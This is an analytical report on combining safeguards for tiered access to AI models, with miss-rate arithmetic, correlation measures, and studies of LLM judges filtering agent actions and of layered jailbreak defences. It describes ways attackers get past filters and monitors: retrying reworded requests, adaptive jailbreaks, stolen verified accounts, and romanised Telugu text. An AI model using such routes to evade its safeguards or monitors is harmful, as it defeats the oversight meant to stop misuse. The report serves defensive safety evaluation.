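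The table lists five possible rules. In the formulas, *t* is the highest tier for which a safeguard is good enough, *m* is a safeguard's miss rate, and *p* is the number of points it earns.

| Rule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement | tier = the lowest of t₁, t₂, … tₙ | Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another |
| Multiply miss rates | total miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ | The safeguards fail independently, and their rates use the same unit |
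| Add points | access if p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ reaches a set total | A point is worth the same wherever it comes from |
| Match trust to capability | safeguards = the table entry for this user's trust and this model's risk | Two ratings cover everything that matters |
| Trade safeguards | allow the swap if risk with the substitute ≤ risk with the original | The substitute stops the same misuse |

### Two meanings of "independent"

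The word "independent" causes confusion here because it can describe either how a developer judges safeguards or how they fail. If a developer judges identity and login security on separate scales, a strong login does not raise the applicant's identity rating. Two safeguards fail independently when an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other attack to get past the second.

NIST rates identity checks and logins on separate scales, and an organisation chooses a level on each. The login scale, called authentication assurance levels, rates how well a login keeps other people out. A support forum for patients, for example, might need strong logins to protect private messages without needing to know anybody's legal name. Until 2017, NIST combined the two into a single level set by the weakest component, so a service that wanted a high rating for its logins also had to identify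 its users thoroughly.

Safeguards rated on separate scales can still fail together. A bank could get the highest rating for both identity and login, and a thief who took over a tester's logged-in computer would still get past both.

### Every requirement must be met

Anthropic comes closest to this rule. An organisation that wants Red Team Access needs adequate logins, devices, network controls, background checks and evidence of its testing work. If it lacks only the background checks, it can expect Defense Access at most, however many certificates it has.

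In effect, Anthropic can give an organisation access up to the highest tier whose requirements it meets in full, although the company doesn't state the rule in those words. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so Anthropic's reviewers can still decide on something lower.

The same rule applies inside the organisation. An employee's effective tier is the lower of the tier Anthropic approved for the organisation and the tier the administrator assigned to them. Anthropic recommends giving each team only the tier its work needs, so Specialized Access should go only to the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks.

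Applicants can easily understand this rule and see what they need to fix. It also stops an attacker from hiding one serious weakness behind several strengths. But it can make very different risks look the same. For example, two companies might each have three safeguards. At the first, each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, while at the second, one misses 10% and the other two miss 1% each. Both companies get the same tier because their weakest safeguards are equally weak. But if the safeguards fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through at the first company and one in 100,000 at the second.

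OpenAI's scheme also looks like a strict minimum, since safeguards relax only when the organisation, user or project, model and request setting all permit it. But OpenAI makes an exception for some models when a user with Daybreak Blue belongs to an organisation with Red approval.

| Organisation's approval | Tier switched on for the request | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
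| Blue | Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard | Standard |
| Red | None | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| Red | Blue | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Standard |
| Red | Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |

OpenAI sets separate thresholds for the organisation and the request, and both must be met. Using Astra without its standard safeguards requires a Red organisation and at least a Blue request, while GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red for both. If OpenAI instead applied the lower of the two tiers, a Blue user in a Red organisation would count as Blue, and Astra would keep its standard safeguards.

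This is reasonable if Red approval means that OpenAI has looked more closely at the employer, which chooses and supervises its own staff. But an administrator might give a junior analyst Blue because he doesn't need Red, without realising that the company's Red approval also relaxes Astra's safeguards for him.

### Multiplying miss rates

Chemical engineers combine safeguards with a method called layer of protection analysis. For a reactor that could overheat, an engineer might work through these steps:

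1. Estimate how often the trouble starts. Say the cooling fails once in 10 years.
2. Estimate how often each protection fails when the plant needs it. Say the operator misses or mishandles the alarm one time in 10, and the relief valve sticks one time in 100.
3. Multiply: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.
4. Compare the result with a limit the company chose beforehand. If the limit is one accident in 100,000 years, the plant needs another layer that fails no more than one time in 10.

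The engineer may count a protection only if it could prevent the accident by itself, shares no critical part with the original fault or another counted protection, and can be tested. For example, if the original fault is a failed sensor that both the cooling controller and the alarm rely on, the alarm doesn't count.

AI developers could usefully be this strict about what counts as a safeguard. A customer's attestation that its laptops are secure would earn little credit, because the developer hasn't tested them. Developers would find it harder to assign failure rates. Engineers have records of how often valves stick, but attackers look for whatever a safeguard misses, so its miss rate can rise once they have studied it.

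The calculation can still show what a developer gives up when it relaxes a safeguard. In an invented example, suppose the public model's classifier misses 5% of harmful attempts, and monitoring misses 30% of the attempts that get past the classifier. Together they let through 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5% of harmful attempts.

Now the developer switches off the classifier for vetted users. Monitoring alone would let through 30%. To get back to 1.5%, vetting must miss a small enough share of attackers, *v*:

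v × 0.30 ≤ 0.015, so v ≤ 0.05

Vetting can therefore miss at most 5% of attackers, the same share as the classifier it replaces. The monitoring rate cancels out because monitoring works equally well in both tiers in this example. If monitoring did worse in a tier of professional testers, because their normal work looks like an attack, and missed 60% of attackers there, vetting could miss only 2.5%.

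The hypothetical vetting process described earlier, which approved 10% of malicious applicants, wouldn't be good enough, because 3% of all malicious applicants would succeed, twice the rate for public access. If attackers could apply up to five times, about 41% would eventually be approved and 12% would succeed.

Vetting must reject an even larger share of attackers if each successful attack does more harm. When a successful attack with the relaxed model does *h* times as much damage as one with the public model, the limit becomes v ≤ 0.05 ÷ h. At 10 times the damage, vetting can approve at most one attacker in 200.

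Even vetting that meets the 5% limit would raise the developer's total risk, because rejected attackers can go back to the public model. If every attacker applied first, 5% would get in and 30% of those would succeed. The other 95% would still have their usual 1.5% chance. About 2.9% of attackers would therefore succeed, nearly double the share before the vetted tier existed. The new tier is as well protected as the old one, but opening it gives attackers an extra chance. The developer has to justify that added risk by the good that defenders do with their access.

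### Per request or per attacker?

The example also hides a problem with units. A classifier judges each request, but vetting judges each applicant. An attacker whom the classifier blocks can reword the request and try again. If the classifier misses 5% of requests and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets past it is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

The classifier that misses 5% of requests therefore lets through at least one request from 92% of attackers who try 50 times. To compare it with vetting, the developer has to convert both rates into the same unit, such as the share of attackers who eventually succeed.

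The unit for monitoring matters just as much. Each row of the next table uses the same 5% and 30% miss rates but assumes they apply to something different. An attacker succeeds by getting one harmful answer past both safeguards.

| Assumption | Attackers who succeed with the classifier on | Most that vetting could miss with the classifier off |
|---|---|---|
| Each attacker tries once | 1.5% | 5% |
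| 50 tries, and monitoring judges the attacker once, from the whole pattern | 28% | 92% |
| 50 tries, and monitoring judges each request but stops only that answer | 53% | 53% |
| 50 tries, and monitoring judges each request and closes the account at the first catch | 2.1% | 7% |

The right-hand column shows what share of attackers vetting must reject to keep the success rate the same after the developer lifts the classifier. In the second row, attackers with 50 tries get past the classifier so often that removing it barely raises the success rate, and vetting that rejected only 8% of them would make up for it. In the last row, monitoring ends most attacks before the attacker can retry, so removing the classifier would raise the success rate a lot, and vetting would have to reject a much larger share of attackers to compensate.

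The rows in this table aren't forecasts, because real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that blocks one version of a request may block all the similar ones, and a trick that works once may keep working. But the table shows that a developer can't set a vetting standard knowing only that its classifier stops 95% of attempts. The developer also needs to know how many tries an attacker gets and how quickly it can close the attacker's account.

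### Adding points

A scorecard gives each piece of evidence a number of points, and anyone who reaches a set total gets access. Australian banks long used a "100-point check" to identify new customers, in which a passport counted for 70 points and a driving licence for 40. This worked well enough because all the documents were evidence of the same thing, the customer's identity.

The method is riskier when the evidence concerns different things. Consider an invented scorecard for a tier that requires 70 points:

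| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Verified passport | 30 |
| Certificate in offensive security | 20 |
| Company registered for at least a year | 20 |
| Hardware security key | 15 |
| Managed laptop with malware protection | 15 |

An applicant who leaves out the passport can still score exactly 70. That person has shown that they can break into computers and that their own laptop is secure, but not who they are, and a criminal could meet both requirements. The scorecard lets good account security make up for missing proof of identity, although the two protect against different people.

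Points can be more rigorous if they represent miss rates. A safeguard gets one point if it misses one attack in 10, two points if it misses one in 100, and so on. Two safeguards with one and two points then total three, which corresponds to one miss in 1,000. Adding points on this scale is the same as multiplying miss rates, so it requires the same independence and care with units. Most scorecards are not based on such measurements.

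OpenAI may use something like a scorecard to assess applicants. It considers identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's likely contribution to security, but it doesn't publish how much weight each factor carries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

Anthropic avoids the passport problem by letting one piece of evidence replace another only when both prove the same thing. A bank's red team, for example, can choose how to prove its skill, but proof of skill can't replace the background checks. This is probably the best use of flexible evidence, because an honest applicant with unusual paperwork can still qualify without skipping a whole category of evidence.

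### Matching trust to capability

OpenAI's list of tiers and models is a matrix, with the user's level of trust on one axis and the model on the other. For example, the Blue tier is enough to relax the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but only the Red tier relaxes them on GPT-6.2 Sol. With a matrix, a developer can ask for more evidence for more dangerous models without subjecting every user to the strictest checks.

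A matrix can mislead when "trust" covers too much. If it rates reputation, a university security lab with famous, honest researchers would land in the top row and get access to the strongest model, even if the researchers share old laptops. Someone else might take over one of those laptops, and neither side of the matrix measures that risk. This may be why OpenAI adds conditions outside its matrix for GPT-6 Cyber, such as a check of the customer's security set-up.

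*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the 2026 proposal for three tiers of access, offers a more formal way to rate the model's side. It scores an AI system from 1 to 3 on each of four scales:

- capability, with most weight on tests of dangerous skills at the border between the upper two tiers
- autonomy, from answering single prompts to acquiring resources and starting other agents
- the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, such as defence or finance
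- its declared purpose and how safely it has behaved in tests

The system's tier is the highest of its four danger scores, and a higher tier means tighter access. A modest tutoring system that can rent computers and launch other agents could score 1 for its purpose and 3 for autonomy, so it would go in Tier 3 despite its educational purpose. This rule is cautious in the same way as taking the lowest safeguard score, because the worst score determines the result in both cases.

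The proposal also limits how widely anyone may offer a system. It represents the breadth of access by *X*, which runs from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone, and requires that

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where *B* is the widest access allowed for a given capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), consequence (*D*) and purpose and safety record (*S*). The limit must not rise with any of the first three, and must not fall as the safety record improves. In another version of the formula, the limit is the widest access that keeps expected harm within a tolerance set by a regulator, taking account of controls such as identity checks, logs and the power to withdraw access.

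These properties are sensible, but nobody could apply them as a rule yet, because the proposal gives no values for *B*, expected harm or the tolerance, and its curves are illustrations. The highest-score rule can also understate combined risks. According to the proposal, autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse, yet a system that scores 2 on all four scales gets the same tier as one that scores 2 on a single scale and 1 on the rest.

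The proposal differs from the developers' programmes mainly in that it rates AI systems and would have regulators or an independent body assign the tiers. Beyond requiring vetted organisations and legitimate purposes, it has no rule for which applicants should get access to a Tier 3 system. Its score could replace a developer's own judgement of how dangerous a model is, but the developer would still have to vet the users.

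### Trading one safeguard for another

Organisations that share sensitive data have been trading one safeguard off against another for much longer than AI developers have. In the early 2000s, Britain's Office for National Statistics developed a framework for this, now called the Five Safes. It divides a decision about access into five parts, each with a rough counterpart in AI.

| Part | Question about research data | Closest counterpart for an AI model |
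|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Permitted tasks |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Vetting |
| Safe settings | Does the place of access prevent misuse? | Account, device and network controls |
| Safe data | How much could the data reveal about someone? | The model's capability and its own refusals |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results identify anyone? | Classifiers and review of answers |

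A statistics office can put a census file online for anyone to download if it has removed enough detail. If it lets researchers study detailed tax records, it may require them to be accredited, to have an approved project, to work in a secure room, and to have every result checked before it leaves. The tax records are much more dangerous than the census file, so the office tightens the other four controls.

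Under tiered access, a developer reasons similarly when it relaxes refusals for vetted people on secure accounts. But a statistics office can hold back a table for days while someone checks it, and a developer can't do that for every answer to a tester who sends 50 requests a day, so it depends more on vetting people and securing the setting. The Five Safes help the office consider all five parts, but experts still have to judge how much extra vetting justifies how much extra detail.

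OpenAI makes trades of this kind within its own company. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

Developers face a similar choice when customers don't want their data kept. OpenAI lets a GPT-6 Cyber project use zero data retention if the customer has set up Private Safety Processing, which replaces one monitoring method with another. Anthropic lets some organisations with an exemption use its cyber programme without data retention, but its programme rules don't list a substitute, so this looks more like an exception than a trade. The exemption covers only internal use. Anthropic still requires retention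 for security products that outside customers use, presumably because it knows less about those customers.

Replacing one safeguard with another that has the same miss rate can still let more attackers through, because the two may stop different people. Suppose 80 attackers apply for access under their own names and 20 steal an approved user's login. A classifier that misses 5% of attackers in both groups would let through five of the 100. Vetting that misses 5% of applicants would let through four of the 80, plus all 20 thieves, since they never apply. Replacing the classifier with vetting would raise the number from five to 24 before monitoring caught any of them, and account security would have to make up the difference.

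### What OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether safeguards are sufficient for its most capable models. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Breaking into a single retailer wouldn't normally qualify, so OpenAI's cyber tiers have to address a lot of misuse outside the framework.

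For a model with "High" capability, OpenAI must list the plausible known ways in which malicious users could cause severe harm. It must then address each of them with at least one of three claims:

- Robustness: users can't get the harmful help, for instance because the model refuses and resists attempts to get around the refusal.
- Usage monitoring: the model may help, but OpenAI stops or catches the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
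- Trust-based access: the people who get access won't use it in a way that risks severe harm.

This mixes two kinds of rule. OpenAI has to cover every route to harm, as in the strict minimum, but it can choose which claim covers each route. If a stranger asks the public model to attack a power grid, OpenAI could rely on the model's robustness. Robustness would be hard to claim for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to carry out advanced requests, so OpenAI would have to rely on trust-based access or monitoring. If someone steals an approved account, trust in the original user no longer helps, and monitoring may be the only claim left.

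Under the framework, OpenAI should also choose how to measure each safeguard and what threshold it must reach. To measure robustness, OpenAI could invite attacks by outside experts and offer rewards to anyone who gets past the refusals. For monitoring, it could test how many attacks its systems detect and how quickly staff respond. For trust-based access, OpenAI lists safeguards such as identity checks, barriers to banned users returning, and different usage limits for different customers. But the only test it suggests for these is to admit more users gradually and monitor them for abuse.

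This makes the evidence for vetting depend on monitoring. If monitoring misses most of the abuse by approved users, vetting will look more effective than it is. OpenAI could test vetting more directly by hiring people to apply with forged documents or shell companies, much as it hires people to attack its models. The framework suggests testing how many accounts an attacker can create undetected, but lists this test under monitoring.

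A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release the model. It considers the model's capability, the possible harms, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's leadership then decides, though a board committee can review the decision and the full board can reverse it. The framework contains no formula for combining the claims and no maximum miss rate. It also leaves unclear whether two claims that are each too weak could be sufficient together.

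*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues that the framework's parallel rules for models that might misbehave on their own don't discuss how much assurance would be enough, and that this is a bigger problem because a single claim can generally suffice. The objection applies equally to the rules for malicious users. A mistake about one claim might do little harm if the others also had to hold, but OpenAI needs to be much surer of a claim it relies on alone.

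The framework is even less specific about its highest level, "Critical". It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but it doesn't list those safeguards. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in September 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 framework and described Astra's stronger safeguards in the announcement. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it.

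OpenAI's later statements put more emphasis on how safeguards combine. In November it said that it uses several layers so that it depends less on any one of them, and that it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, similarly calls for OpenAI to weigh the scale and probability of the remaining harm, add a safety margin, and record the conditions under which its justification might no longer hold.

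Assessing safeguards together is better than approving each one separately, because two safeguards that look adequate on their own may both depend on the same login. But it also gives OpenAI more room for judgement, which makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. For each tier, OpenAI could publish the routes to harm it considered, the safeguards it counted against each route, and those safeguards' miss rates per attacker. Customers and regulators could then check whether vetting makes up for the filters OpenAI removes.

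## Do the safeguards fail independently?

Multiplying miss rates gives the right answer only when the failures are unrelated. For two safeguards, A and B, this formula always holds:

P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The last term is a conditional miss rate, the share of attacks B misses among those that got past A. If it equals B's miss rate on attacks in general, the two safeguards fail independently, and the developer can multiply their miss rates to estimate the share of attacks that get past both. If attacks that beat A also tend to beat B, the conditional rate is higher and that estimate is too low.

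In the earlier example, a classifier missed 5% of harmful attempts and monitoring missed 30% of the attempts that got past it, so 1.5% got through both. Multiplying the two rates was correct because the 30% applied only to attempts the classifier had missed. If a developer instead measured 30% on a general mix of attacks, multiplying could give the wrong answer. The attempts that get past the classifier may be the subtle ones, and if monitoring missed 70% of those, 3.5% would get through.

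Independence matters more as safeguards are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail at once in one of every 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, the same rate as a single protection.

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that each safeguard has a separate chance to stop the attack. In OpenAI's two-stage check, the second model examines only what the fast classifier has flagged, so a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If the classifier missed 2% of harmful requests and the second model missed 10% of those it saw, the pair would miss 2% + (98% × 10%) = 11.8%, not the 0.2% that multiplying the two rates gives. The second stage is there to reduce false alarms, so a developer shouldn't count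 it as another layer of protection.

### Correlation and common causes

The usual measure of shared failure is a correlation called φ (phi). It is 0 when two safeguards fail independently, positive when they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two safeguards that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09φ. Even a correlation of φ = 0.1 nearly doubles the rate, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

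φ can be misleading when one safeguard is much better than the other. Suppose one misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, including every attack the better one misses. The overlap is then as large as it can be, but φ is only 0.30, because it can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal.

Engineers who assess safety equipment often use a beta factor instead. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, such as a power cut, which disables its partner too. If two similar safeguards each miss a share *m*, and a share *β* of those misses has a common cause, then roughly

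P(both miss) = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and a tenth of each one's misses come from a common cause (a beta factor of 10%), then 1.81% of attacks get past both. The common cause accounts for more than half of these joint misses.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any component, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. If two safeguards each miss 1% of easy attacks and 19% of hard ones, and half the attacks are hard, each misses 10% overall. Even if they fail independently within each group, both miss 0.01% of the easy attacks and 3.61% of the hard ones. That averages 1.81%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent across all attacks.

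A developer that knew only how often the safeguards fail together couldn't tell whether the failures had a common cause or whether some attacks were hard for all the safeguards to stop. If there is a common cause, the developer should separate whatever the safeguards share. Separation doesn't help if the attacks themselves are hard to stop, and the developer then needs a safeguard that is weak against different attacks.

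Safeguards built by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that if some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, independently developed versions tend to fail on the same ones. A year later, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures in an experiment and found that it didn't hold.

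### Filters on an AI agent's actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of whether safeguards fail independently. It covers AI agents that can run commands, delete databases or publish files. Developers often put several filters between such an agent and the outside world, each of which allows or blocks the agent's next action.

Yang collected 1,119 actions, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block", and measured five filters' misses on the 560 labelled "block". One filter was a rule layer, a non-AI list of 174 text patterns. The other four were judges, language models that read the proposed action and gave a verdict. Three judges were Claude models, and the fourth was recorded as GPT-5.5.

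| Pair | Miss rates on their own | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |

The φ values follow from the counts, but the conditional rates make the contrast clearer. In the first row, the judge missed about 9% of the dangerous actions that the rules had missed, close to its usual miss rate of 10.5%. In the second row, each judge missed 49% of the dangerous actions that the other had missed.

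To express this as a single number, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the same protection. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of attacks, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate *P* and taking logarithms gives

n = ln P ÷ ln g

For *g*, Yang uses the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The two judges have the same miss rate, so *g* is 0.105:

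n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

Two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, so the second adds roughly a third of what a developer would expect from multiplying their miss rates. The rules and the judge are equivalent to about 2.1 layers, which means they missed the same action slightly less often than expected by chance. With only seven joint misses, that difference could easily be luck.

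On this count, two layers that overlap completely score 1 only if their miss rates are equal, and higher otherwise. Yang tried a crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, and its pairs with the judges would have scored at least 1.83 even with complete overlap. A score near 2 for such a pair is almost no evidence of independence, so Yang reports the lowest possible score beside each result.

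The pattern held for the other pairs. Any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules paired with any judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang added a DeepSeek model as a judge on two of the three sets of actions, and its pairs with the other four judges were worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers. A developer that buys a second AI filter from a competitor may therefore get less extra protection than it expects.

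A safeguard's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it added to the others. Yang took each possible trio of judges, added either the rules or the fourth judge, and counted the dangerous actions that only the new layer blocked. Across the four trios, the rules blocked 86 such actions and the fourth judge blocked 22. Extra rules for cloud systems then cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they blocked nothing that a trio had missed.

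These counts treat an action sent to a human reviewer as a miss, since nothing has stopped it yet. If referrals count as catches, the totals are 31 for the rules and 21 for a fourth judge. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate is 9.8% if referrals count as misses and 1.4% if they count as catches. The same choice matters when monitoring access tiers, where a flag should count as a catch only if a reviewer acts on it in time.

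### How far the result reaches

Yang's evidence that judges overlap is fairly strong. The overlap appeared again when Yang repeated the work with fixed model versions, even though individual miss rates changed greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 of the 560 actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, but pairs of judges still scored well below 2.

The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker. Because there were so few cases that both missed, the pair in the table could be worth anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5 layers. Yang found no correlation between rules and judges, but no pair passed the formal test for independence that Yang had set in advance, so the result doesn't show that there is none.

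The test also favored the rules, because Yang's own project produced both the rules and the test actions, and had adjusted the rules using many of those actions. On the set that the rules weren't designed for, they missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so even if they failed independently of a judge, they would let through about half of whatever the judge missed. On a collection of risky code from another team, where every filter missed most cases, the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

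More importantly, nobody in the experiment was trying to beat the filters. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, then keep rewording it until the judge approved. Two filters that fail independently on a fixed list of actions can therefore fail together against someone searching for an action that both miss.

The experiment also tested filters on actions, not controls on who gets access. Its results apply most directly to safeguards that rely on language models reading the same text, such as a model's refusals, a classifier that screens its answers and an automated monitor. An identity check uses different evidence, so its failures may overlap less with theirs. But this is an inference from how the safeguards work, and the 1980s experiments are a reason to be careful with such inferences.

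### Layered jailbreak defences

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did include an attacker who adapts. It tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give answers it should refuse. The safeguards protected two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The automated attacks took account of the safeguard they faced and pursued 100 harmful requests in three independent runs.

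The safeguards were meant to be diverse:

- two filters that look for unusual text in the prompt
- a guard model that classifies prompts and answers
- two probes that read the protected model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a method that tries several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority

Before measuring anything, Alotaibi and Ahmed separated three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker can write a new prompt for each. The second is whether a single prompt gets past both of two safeguards. The third, the one that matters to a developer, is what an attacker achieves against the whole stack. The answer to one doesn't settle the others, since the next safeguard may block a prompt written to get past the first.

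On the first question, φ for the 15 pairs on Vicuna ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, leaving out the guard model. None of these correlations is clearly higher than the 0.620 the researchers found between the successes of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Five pairs exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the noise.

Most of the shared failure therefore came from the requests. Vicuna readily complied with some and refused others, whichever safeguards surrounded it. After the researchers allowed for this, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. This is the same effect as in the invented example with easy and hard attacks. The researchers couldn't attribute the joint failures to a particular pair of mechanisms, but that doesn't mean the safeguards were independent, because a developer still suffers the joint failures whatever causes them.

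Five of the seven safeguards also had almost no effect. Attacks succeeded on between 72% and 75% of requests with each of them, compared with 74% with no safeguard. When the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, two blocked none. The correlation between those two was 1.000 because both passed on whatever Vicuna answered. A developer should check that a safeguard stops some attacks before testing whether it fails independently of the others.

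The guard model was the exception, cutting the success rate to 3%, but a different kind of automated attack succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. A safeguard's strength and its overlap with other safeguards both depend on the attacker, so a developer can't measure them once and reuse the figures.

To see what the rest could do together, the researchers attacked a stack of the six safeguards without the guard model.

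| How to estimate what gets past the six safeguards | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Multiply their separate miss rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that got past every safeguard separately | 47.3% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57.3% |
| Attack only the strongest of the six | 64.7% |

The 14% follows from the published success rates and shows how inaccurate multiplication can be. Each safeguard's rate includes the requests that Vicuna would have refused by itself, so multiplying the rates counts the same refusals six times. A developer could easily make this mistake by measuring its classifier, monitoring and model refusals on a system in which all three are running.

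Counting the requests that beat every safeguard avoids that error, but the estimate was still 10 percentage points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the safeguards interact once assembled, but some of the gap may be due to chance. The attack doesn't succeed on exactly the same requests each time, and a request drops out of the count if any of six separate attacks happens to fail. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna, each with a success rate of 74% and with a correlation of 0.620 between them, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The count for the two probes was also about 67%, and attacks on the assembled pair succeeded 75% of the time, a difference that chance alone could explain.

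The interaction between safeguards is much clearer on harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. Together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. On another set of harmless prompts, the combined safeguards refused 398 of 400. Adding layers can therefore block more legitimate requests, and protect less, than separate tests suggest.

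Llama-2, which refuses more readily, gave a similar result for the stack. Attacks succeeded on 6.3% of requests, compared with the 1.3% that the separate tests predicted. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages won't carry over to Claude or GPT-6. But the need to test an access tier's safeguards together, against people trying to get past all of them, should carry over.

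### What the safeguards of an access tier share

Neither experiment included vetting or account security. Even without measurements, a developer can list the conditions under which each safeguard would fail and look for conditions that would make more than one safeguard fail.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques that aim to make AI systems behave as intended, checking each against seven general ways to fail. They found that three of the cheapest techniques, including training on human feedback and training on AI feedback, share almost all their failure modes because they rely on the same training process. The techniques with the fewest failure modes would be expensive or produce less capable systems. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on their own judgements about which failure modes each technique has. But the method suits access tiers well, since many of the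 shared causes of failure are visible in how the programmes are set up.

The entries in the following table are also judgements.

| Shared cause | Vetting | Account security | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen verified account | The real user passed it | Has failed | Weaker, because attack work is normal for the account |
| Malicious insider | Passed honestly | Can't help, because the login is genuine | Weaker, because the insider knows what looks normal |
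| Dishonest or careless employer | May rest on false statements | Attested controls may not exist | Weaker if it relies on the employer's description of the work |
| One vendor for several checks | Several checks may fail at once | Affected if the vendor also handles account recovery | Affected if it uses the vendor's results |
| Monitoring relaxed after vetting | Has failed for this attacker | Unaffected | Weaker by design |

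Someone who steals an account bypasses vetting, while a malicious insider has passed it and may have been honest at the time. The thief is probably easier to detect, because the account's behaviour may suddenly change. An insider can wait for a real assignment and add one extra target to it. Requiring a stronger login or a company laptop doesn't stop the insider, who is entitled to use both.

Employers are a less obvious common cause of failure. In Anthropic's upper tiers, the company applying chooses the users and vouches for their background checks, their permission to test and the security of their devices. If the company is a front for criminals, all these safeguards fail together, and even an honest but poorly managed company could fail at several. Independent evidence, such as an outside auditor's report, is more useful here than another attestation from the company.

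Sharing a vendor is efficient, but it means one error can affect several checks. Persona checks identities for Anthropic and companies for OpenAI. A forged document that fools its software might work with both developers, so approval by one is weak evidence for the other. If one vendor checked both an applicant's passport and the company registration, a fault in its system could undermine two pieces of evidence that a reviewer thought were independent. Yang's DeepSeek result suggests that using different vendors doesn't guarantee independence either, because they may train similar software on similar fakes.

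Language can also cause safeguards to fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. If neither the filter on requests nor the filter on answers works on such text, an attack that uses it can get past both. A developer that tested its filters only in English wouldn't see the problem.

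Developers create the last cause in the table themselves when they monitor trusted users less. An attacker who has fooled the vetting then faces weaker monitoring. This policy raises the conditional miss rate, however good the detection software is. OpenAI monitors the Research tier of its biology programme less strictly than Discovery. If it does so because it trusts Research users more, it is relying on vetting twice, once to admit people and again to justify watching them less.

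### What a stolen account does to the numbers

In the earlier example, vetting replaced the classifier and missed 5% of attackers. Monitoring missed 30% of those who got in, so 1.5% of all attackers succeeded.

Now suppose that 10% of attackers hold a stolen verified account. Vetting stops none of these attackers, and monitoring misses 60% of them. All these rates are invented.

- Attackers who apply: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.35%
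- Attackers with a stolen account: 0.10 × 1 × 0.60 = 6%
- Total: 7.35%

Nearly five times as many attackers get through, and thieves account for about four-fifths of them.

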